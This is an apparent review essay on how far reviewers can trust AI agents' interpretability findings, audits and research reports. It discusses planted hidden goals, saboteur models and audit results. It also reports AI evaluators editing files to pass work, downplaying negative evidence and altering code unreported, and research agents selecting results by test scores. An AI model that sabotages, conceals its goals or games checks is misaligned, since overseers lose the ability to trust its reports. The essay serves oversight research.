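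This kind of elimination works for multiple-choice questions but not for an open-ended description of a head. A scientist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established biology. But prior knowledge appears to explain much of the result. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents could analyse the data but were less likely to follow the evidence when they recognised the genes.

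Agents also neglect evidence while they work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the logs they analysed, an agent obtained a result and didn't use it. An agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26%. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the logs, so the exact percentages depend on its labels.

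When a finding concerns a well-known circuit, a reviewer can ask the agent's underlying language model to describe the component without running any experiments, then compare that answer with the agent's final description. If the two match, agreement with published work is not evidence that the agent discovered the answer, though its experiments may still have confirmed it. Rerunning the agent with results from a different component would show whether its description depends on the data.

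## Agents in audits of language models and vision models

Developers also use agents to investigate whole models, including some already in public use, and cite the results in safety reports. The agent tries to explain something a model did, such as making a coding mistake or giving a misleading answer, rather than the function of one component. There is usually no expert explanation to compare with the agent's, so readers depend heavily on which experiments the agent ran and which cases its developers published.

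### How CHIVE investigates unexpected behaviour

CHIVE, the prompt-editing system that Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026, runs a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An agent also built on Claude Opus 4.6 then runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes. A separate judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

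In the paper's main example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, the error rate was 57%.

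CHIVE gives its agent less freedom than MAIA had. Before the experiments start, the screening model writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and another model applies that question to every response, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour when an edit fails to change it. The agent must also report the hypotheses it rejected, with the measured rates, though it still chooses which edits to try.

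### Why a compelling explanation is not ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues say the written explanations are often compelling, but they expect many to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so they use only the measured results of the prompt edits as labels in their tests. Anyone can rename the parameters again and count the errors. The count alone does not show that the agent is right to explain the errors by saying the names led Gemma to override its own correct arithmetic.

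The short explanation that the team prints beside the randomNum example mentions only the parameter names, but the full report contains evidence that something else also affected the error rate. The agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to stay helpful. To test this, it asked Gemma to look for bugs, and the error rate fell from 87% to 43%. The agent marked the hypothesis "refuted" because the error persisted. With 30 responses per batch, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the request had an effect, perhaps because it made Gemma check its arithmetic.

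The judge offers limited protection against such errors. In the evaluation runs it was another instance of Opus 4.6, so it may have shared the agent's blind spots, and it could review only the experiments the agent chose to run. About 10% of the measured results did not reproduce when a second agent repeated each edit from its written description, and about another 10% of edits changed more than one thing at once. The team removed both groups from its evaluation.

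Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to write explanations of their own behaviour in CHIVE's format. They gave each explanation to other models, which had to predict how prompt edits would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to offer confident, specific experiments that were often wrong. Unlike CHIVE's agent, they did not run their experiments, but a reader who saw only the text might struggle to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

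### Four chosen cases and twenty random ones

The four hand-picked cases are easy to understand. In one, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another, a model helped an employee evade safety and legal review, and the agent traced this to a system instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

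Such cases don't show how often CHIVE finds a cause this clear. A reader can estimate that by counting how many of the 20 random investigations have a single convincing cause and how many end in something vague. With only 20, the estimate would be rough. If half looked convincing, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Karvonen and colleagues' filtering suggests that the four are unusually clear, though the team did not score the two sets against each other. They had a language model rate how concrete each proposed mechanism was, and discarded the vague ones. A typical vague mechanism was that a story with certain elements tends to give its hero a certain name. This step and another that balanced true and false claims removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims, depending on the model and the source of prompts. For Gemma, the number of claims fell from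 4,433 to 1,637.

One of the four is less clear than the others. A model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, and the agent attributed this to a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB. The behaviour also appeared with other MATLAB prompts and never with R or JavaScript, so the agent had found when it happens, but calling it a default adds little about why it happens.

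If the 20 random cases come from investigations that passed the judge, they represent accepted explanations rather than all attempts. Because CHIVE searches for unexpected behaviour, neither set can show how often a model behaves unexpectedly.

### Testing three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test whether interpretability tools help an agent explain behaviour. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim that a specific edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The measured change was at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. The false claims were plausible because CHIVE's agent had chosen to test them.

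Some predictors could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at a chosen token in words. A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at that token, each with an automatically written label. The tools could only read activations, because changing the input or the activations would come close to running the experiment itself.

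The table gives the results for Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
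| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result also held for a second subject model, on the unfiltered claims, and with more or fewer tool calls. The team had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but this produced no gain.

The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma wrongly told a user that an odd expression in some code prevented compiler optimisation, when the expression was an artefact of the program that had produced the code. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but never the surrounding code. This helped the predictor see that Gemma had memorised the association between the expression and compiler optimisation, and would repeat it without the context.

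In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions at that word were often about examples of famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In a report, those descriptions would have looked like strong support for the wrong explanation.

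The main problem was that the outputs rarely connected cause and effect. They usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only three (0.6%).

A second judge found weaker hints, meaning at least one output that supported the proposed cause, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Finding such an output multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.6, which would raise a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 61%. It would be less useful to a reviewer who has read the transcript, because adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions barely changed the score.

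### Tool outputs in system cards

These results matter for system cards, the reports in which developers describe their safety tests of a model. Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic, where three of the four work, often uses tools like these for its system cards. They defend the practice by arguing that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd creative choices, whereas system cards deal with more sophisticated behaviours, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, which the tools may represent more clearly. They add that system cards often concern what a model believed at the time, and that evidence of concealment can be valuable even if it doesn't identify a cause.

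A comment under the forum version of their announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, takes a similar view. Its author, apparently co-author Samuel Marks, says the test is fair and the result is a reason to think less of the tools. But Marks expects the tools to help most where behavioural experiments are hardest. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion, which is very hard to build.

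That is a good reason to keep developing the tools, but it also means readers can't easily check the tools in the cases where developers most want to use them. Karvonen and colleagues accept that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones. They also point out that claims about beliefs often imply a cause. If a system card reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

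Investigators can also pick out tool outputs that are unusually specific or surprising. Karvonen and colleagues think such outputs may carry more information than the average output in their test. They may be right, but a long transcript gives a tool many chances to produce a striking output by accident. If an irrelevant but suggestive description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one about 63% of the time. To judge a printed example, a reader would need to know how many tokens the investigators examined and how often the tool produces similar outputs in ordinary transcripts.

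Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues tried a related comparison on four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The team described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

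The team knew the answers when it wrote those descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Investigators would also have to test a guess before they knew it was correct. Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that the tool revealed something investigators wouldn't otherwise have considered.

### Auditing agents and planted flaws

Researchers can test an auditing agent by training a flaw into a model and asking the agent to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three auditing agents. An investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations,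 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours but also produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

The abridged transcripts published with this work each show an agent succeeding. In the one featured in the announcement, the investigator checks whether a model recommends bottled water too often, finds that it does, and writes "BINGO!" This fairly illustrates how an agent can succeed, but the single investigator failed in 87% of runs, and a reader who skipped the statistics would think it usually succeeded. Anthropic also released some of the investigator's transcripts in full.

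In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool.

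This score doesn't penalise false findings. At a 58% success rate, as few as 5.8% of the predictions could be correct, if each successful run had one correct prediction among ten. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may have described real quirks that the original Llama model already had. A developer auditing a new model wouldn't know which predictions were correct and would need to investigate all ten.

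Some tools created false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' activations to make the models more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator agent spent time on these confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A transcript of such a confession would be genuine and alarming, but the tool would have caused the confession. Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri, also distracted the investigator. When it had these summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and often followed leads from Petri, such as self-preservation, instead of its own.

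The paper's case studies show how a well-chosen example can differ from the average. In one, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without additional tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about AI governance. But sparse autoencoders helped little across the benchmark, and several other tools did better on this model, succeeding in up to 15 of 16 runs.

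These planted flaws may also be easier for interpretability tools to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow training tends to leave traces of the flaw in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated to the flaw. An agent can look for concepts that don't fit the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

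### What a human auditor saw

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's audit procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, but not to evade audits. The other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such audits at Anthropic, had two hours to decide which of the agent's findings to believe and identify the saboteurs, using its summary reports, scores and transcripts.

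Bowman classified all five correctly, which would happen about once in 32 attempts by coin toss. Bowman gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model less than 50%.

The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also produced transcripts showing clear sabotage by the other two, and even explicit statements of intent, and had almost always scored and summarised these transcripts correctly when it handled them individually. The agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report, because all five models also misbehaved in more erratic ways. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

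Selecting extreme examples helped here because the auditor needed to know whether a model ever commits sabotage, and a few clear cases can answer that. But the same method turned up an alarming transcript in which a benign model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Someone who received only that transcript might have called the model a saboteur. Bowman looked for more clear examples, which required access to the other transcripts, and couldn't substantiate any.

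The test involved one experienced auditor and saboteurs that made little effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that resembles honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. An auditor would then have to compare how often each model makes such mistakes, because no single transcript would be conclusive.

### Findings about widely used vision models

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* also applies its agent, SAIA, to two vision models that others had trained. It reports that CLIP's image encoder recognises teachers by their classroom surroundings, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The paper illustrates both findings with generated images that should score high or low if SAIA's description is right, and gives their actual scores.

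These are general claims about how the models behave. The printed images directly support narrower ones, such as that some pictures of teachers in classrooms score higher than some pictures of teachers elsewhere. SAIA's test of its own conclusions is stronger evidence, but the prompts for that test hold only the suspected attribute constant and let everything else vary. Pictures of people on crosswalks may also tend to show the whole person clearly, which could raise the score by itself. Removing the crosswalk from a street photograph while leaving the pedestrian untouched would test the crosswalk's effect more directly.

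The size of the effect also matters for road safety, because a lower score makes YOLOv8 miss a pedestrian only if the score falls below the threshold for reporting a detection. To show that crosswalks make such misses less common, researchers would need many photographs of pedestrians on and off crosswalks, chosen without regard to the detector's scores.

MAIA's search for settings in which a classifier does badly on an ImageNet class has the same limit. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of asking in which contexts a model fails to recognise Labradors. The answer "in snow" would be a claim about failure rates, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, and few of them will show any one setting.

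## What human reviewers miss in agent-written interpretability research

Agents can also carry out whole interpretability projects, from planning to writing the report. Here too, a reviewer who reads only the report sees evidence the agent selected, but the agent normally leaves code and logs that the reviewer can check the report against. Researchers have begun to measure how much this checking helps and whether another AI system can do it.

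### Thirty projects, each checked by a person and an agent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, compared how human experts and an AI agent evaluated 30 interpretability projects. In ten projects, an AI agent tried to replicate a published finding, such as the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers, with public code.

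One of three experts checked each project, and so did MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code that can run a project's code. Both used the same pass-or-fail checklist. It covers, for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code runs, whether repeating the work gives results within 5% of the original, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. To repeat the work, MechEvalAgent starts a new session with the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the reported conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

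The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 more. Of the 138 failures that either found, the experts missed 37% and MechEvalAgent missed 14%. The experts took their time, spending 2.2 hours per project on average, from 1 hour for a replication to 3.35 hours for a human-written project. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human-written one.

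The agents' research scored slightly lower than the humans' on this checklist. The two groups of agent-written projects passed 75.0% and 75.7% of the checks, and the human projects passed 78.9%. The clearest difference was in statistics, where all 20 agent-written projects failed the check for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, compared with 4 of the 10 human projects. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a striking result is due to chance.

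### What the reports left out

A research agent studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well the circuit it had found matched the full model. The report didn't mention that the code had calculated this from only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got 0.72. The expert who checked this project noticed nothing wrong.

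The shortcut made the result look slightly worse, so there is no reason to suspect that the agent picked the 20 examples to improve it. If the examples were the data points, a true correlation of 0.72 would often come out anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.88 in a sample of 20, so 0.66 is unremarkable. The problem is that the agent left out the sample size, and a reader would give 0.66 far more weight than 20 examples can support. On another project, the same shortcut could just as easily have made the correlation look too high.

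The replication of the indirect-object circuit had a more obvious fault. The research agent measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct name remained when only the circuit was active. A perfect circuit would score 100%, but this one scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, perhaps because it remembered the published finding. The expert did object this time, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent cited the −4.2% score.

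The experts' comments were often this vague. In a project on unanswerable questions, the expert again wrote only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent pointed out that disabling the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit matters. MechEvalAgent's comment is much more useful for deciding whether to believe the project.

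Sometimes an agent's code does not do what the agent says it does. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk about an earlier stage of the same project, describes a research agent whose "validation" step only checked whether a component was on the list of components the agent had been given. Another agent claimed to have run ablation studies, in which researchers disable a component and measure the effect, but its code contained none. Reviewers who read such claims in a report have no reason to doubt them.

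Reading the code also showed that one expert's criticism of an agent was wrong. The expert faulted the agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without explanation, but the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

The experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were the average over the full task. The expert noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone. This kind of selection can make an ordinary component look important. Rerunning the code would reproduce +0.13 and appear to confirm the claim. To catch the error, the reviewer had to compare what the number measured with what the report claimed it showed.

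### How far to trust the counts

Bai and colleagues' total of 51 extra failures probably overstates how much the experts missed. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed least on an item about redundant code, matching in only 30% to 40% of projects. MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks as redundant where the experts did not. These roughly 20 disagreements could account for up to two-fifths of the 51 failures, and redundant code doesn't make a finding false.

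MechEvalAgent also had three attempts at each project, whereas each expert made one pass. The team recorded a failure if any of the three runs reported one. When the team instead required at least two runs to report a failure, more items passed and agreement with the experts rose from just above 80% to 89.4%. Some of the failures recorded under the original rule had therefore appeared in only one run.

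The published counts are also inconsistent. According to an appendix, the issues that only MechEvalAgent found averaged 1.57 per project for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalisation. Over 30 projects, that is about 137 issues, not 51. This total is close to 138, the number of issues that either side found, so the appendix figures may mistakenly include all issues.

The three experts co-wrote the paper and also rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension. These ratings suggest that most of its objections were sound, but people tend to be generous to a system they have built. Only one expert checked each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would have found the same failures. If a second expert would also have found dozens of failures that the first missed, MechEvalAgent's advantage may come from a second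 look rather than from using an agent.

The checklist's test of generalisation is also lenient. MechEvalAgent could try up to three new models or datasets, and a finding passed if it held in at least one example. With three independent attempts, a finding that held in only half of new cases would pass 87.5% of the time. The test therefore lets a finding pass on a selected success, a weakness it should detect in the research. Every agent-written project passed the test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee a result transfers to other models.

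### Evaluating without the code

The team also tested two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent, one that could read only the final report and one that could read the whole repository but couldn't run anything. Agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each item.

Both restricted versions of the evaluator reported too many failures rather than too few, especially on the items about reproducing and generalising the results. They couldn't run the code, so they had no good way to tell whether it ran without error, and they tended to answer no. Part of the drop therefore came from checklist items that require running the code. The experiment shows that an evaluator needs to run the code to complete this checklist accurately, but it doesn't measure how many of the hidden errors a careful reader of the report would have missed.

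### Other measurements of the value of logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using machine-learning papers written by two automated research systems. For each of four flaws, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the flaw once with only the paper and once with the logs and code as well.

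| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flawed projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
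| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than guessing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites slightly higher figures, 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of the study.

Reporting only the best test results is the flaw closest to this report's subject. From the paper alone, the auditor flagged 32% of the projects with this flaw and 25% of those without it. If a reviewer initially thought a project was 50% likely to have the flaw, a flag would raise that estimate to only 56%. With the logs and code as well, a flag would raise it to 71%, but even then the auditor missed a third of the selective reports.

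The overall gain may also be inflated. The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused metrics on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted these flaws by hand and, for training on test data, edited the logs to match. The improvements were largest for these two flaws, at 34.5 and 24.5 percentage points, compared with 15 and 16.5 for the others. The auditor also had instructions on which flaw to look for and how to recognise it, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have.

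The same study shows how selection can arise from a system's design. One of the two systems, The AI Scientist v2, can see test results when it chooses which of several experiments to develop or report. The team took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system then chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0%. It also didn't always disclose in its papers what data it had used. In several runs, it used a subset of the supplied data or made up its own, and it sometimes reported 100% accuracy on a task where wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 80%. A reader who knew about the wrong labels would have spotted this from the paper, but other readers would have needed the code.

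Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar gap in 117 papers by three coding agents in 13 fields of computer science, including interpretability. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The two kinds of review used different systems and instructions, so the extra files may not explain all of the drops.

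Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its files. They found results or settings that didn't match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A reviewer can't tell from a report's polish how likely its numbers are to be real, and that likelihood depends heavily on which agent wrote it.

Human reviewers can disagree about a paper's integrity even when they have its full records. *FARS* (Tang, Sun et al., 2026) recruited volunteers to review 140 papers from an automated research system and gave them the code, logs and raw outputs. The volunteers reported integrity problems, such as invented results or citations, in 39 papers. Only 47 of the 282 reviews reported such problems, so at least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by just one reviewer. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but for the others, another reviewer with the same files must have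 missed the problem or not considered it serious. No group reviewed the papers without the files, so the study can't show how much the files helped.

Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating and 2% of those with the highest. Tang and colleagues conclude that the problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. Reviewers may also have lowered their ratings after finding a problem, or searched the files of bad papers more thoroughly. In the second case, they would be most likely to miss a hidden flaw in a convincing report.

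All of this evidence concerns mistakes and careless reporting. Full records may help reviewers much less when a researcher intends to mislead them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors had complete logs and runnable code but did little better than chance at recognising research that an expert had deliberately corrupted.

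### AI evaluators as a remedy

Reviewers who lack time to run the code can have another agent run it, but that agent's behavior then needs checking too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. When told to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only parts of it or altered the copy without reporting it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked changes with version control. Zhang and colleagues prevented file edits by giving their AI reviewers read-only access. These measures don't stop an evaluator from interpreting ambiguous results too favorably, and Bai and colleagues still observed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback. Running the evaluation three times and counting a failure if any run reports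 one offsets this leniency but produces more false alarms.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often an AI auditor of scientific code flagged faulty and correct programs. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of correct ones. When a flag in any of eight readings counted, it flagged 72.8% and 36.0%. Faulty programs were therefore about 3.1 times as likely as correct ones to be flagged in one reading, but only about twice as likely to be flagged at least once in eight. Some of the flagged programs classed as correct may have been faulty, since the tests used to class them were imperfect.

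Ordinary software can do some of the checking. Dong tested a script that checks whether every number in a report matches the file it came from. It caught all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results or logs, but none of the 25 in which the report, results and log all contained the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The script would presumably have passed both the correlation of 0.66 and the −4.2%, because the research agents had copied those numbers correctly.

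Omissions are harder to detect than errors in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. The reviewers saw only the papers, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. An agent makes the same kind of error when it leaves out a sample size or a failed test.

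AI evaluators seem most useful for the work that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code, though one thought this was the only thing they did better than the human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reliably found technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context, much as MechEvalAgent missed the misuse of the +0.13.

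Judging whether research is worth doing is harder still, even for people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, chosen because experienced researchers had confidently given the two proposals clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

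## Experiments on whether people can discount selected or persuasive evidence

A reviewer who knows how an agent chose its examples can in theory correct for the choice. A fairly simple experiment could show whether reviewers actually manage this.

Experimenters would program artificial units, like those in MAIA's tests, and write a true and a false description of each. Each reviewer would see either five exemplars that an agent had picked because they fitted the description, or five that a script had drawn at random from everything the agent tested. Half the reviewers in each group would also be told how their exemplars were chosen. Every reviewer would then estimate the probability that the description was true.

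As in the mask example, a random sample should change reviewers' estimates a lot. But if they start at 50% and see five successes that they know came from 40 tests, their estimates should barely change. If they finished at 80%, the display would have misled them badly.

No published study appears to have had people decide, from selected exemplars alone, whether to believe a description. The online workers who judged MAIA's descriptions had a different task, in which they saw the true label of each artificial unit and chose which of two descriptions matched it better.

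### People who judge units from their strongest exemplars

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 participants rated automatically generated descriptions of 60 neurons on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers took the neurons in numerical order instead of picking interesting ones, but the descriptions covered only each neuron's highest range of activation.

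One rating asked whether a description had the right level of detail for the visible parts of the images. Participants gave "bird" high marks for a neuron whose images mostly showed birds' heads and for another whose images mostly showed wings. "Bird" fits all of these images, so participants couldn't have found out that it was too broad without pictures of other parts of birds that left the neuron inactive. The paper presents these two cases as examples, so they don't show how often raters were this lenient.

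Predicting activations is a stricter task. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 21 people saw five of the most strongly activating images for each of two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, with the activation marked on each patch. They named the concept, then predicted a low, medium or high activation for each of 16 patches in ten images, half of them strongly activating and half random. The task took 25 minutes on average, so one person would need about 21 hours to check 100 features this way. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The examples had helped these people least, so any accuracy figure for the rest will overstate how well people do the task.

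In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, with 323 online participants, to test whether exemplars help people predict what causes a unit's response. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They also saw two copies of another photograph that activated the unit strongly, each with a square patch covering a different area, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

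The reference images differed between groups of 50 people. One group saw synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Other groups saw the photographs that activated it most strongly, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs with everything blurred except one important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

The control group chose correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The synthetic images raised this to 67%, and the other displays raised it to between 66% and 67%. The strongest exemplars therefore added about seven percentage points. The researchers had also made the test favourable by placing the two patches where they lowered the activation most and least. Two of the researchers took the test themselves, and no kind of display stood out for them either.

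The blurred photographs resemble the partly darkened images that MAIA's tools returned. Pointing people to the important region made them no more accurate than showing them the whole photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues used only extreme images as references, so their experiment doesn't compare selected exemplars with random ones. It does suggest that reviewers learn less from a unit's best images about what causes its response than they might expect. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people predicted which image would activate a unit strongly. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people, so expertise may not help much either.

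*Two4Two* (2021) resembles the missing experiment in one respect, because its designers generated the images and could plant biases in them. Thirty participants looked at a grid of 150 images arranged by the network's predictions and rated the plausibility of six hypotheses about what the network had learned. The grid included images that the network classified less confidently, which a display of top exemplars would leave out. But the study tested whether people could notice a bias in such a grid, not whether a chosen set of images would mislead them.

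### People who know that evidence is missing

Economists have tested more directly whether people allow for selection. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants had to estimate the average of the six and could earn up to €18 for accuracy. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added others only if needed to reach three. Before starting, participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly.

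In one round, the first number was 150, and people who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. They knew that the two hidden numbers were below 100, so they should have counted each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90. That gives an estimate of 110, whereas averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was 119. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number answered 110 on average.

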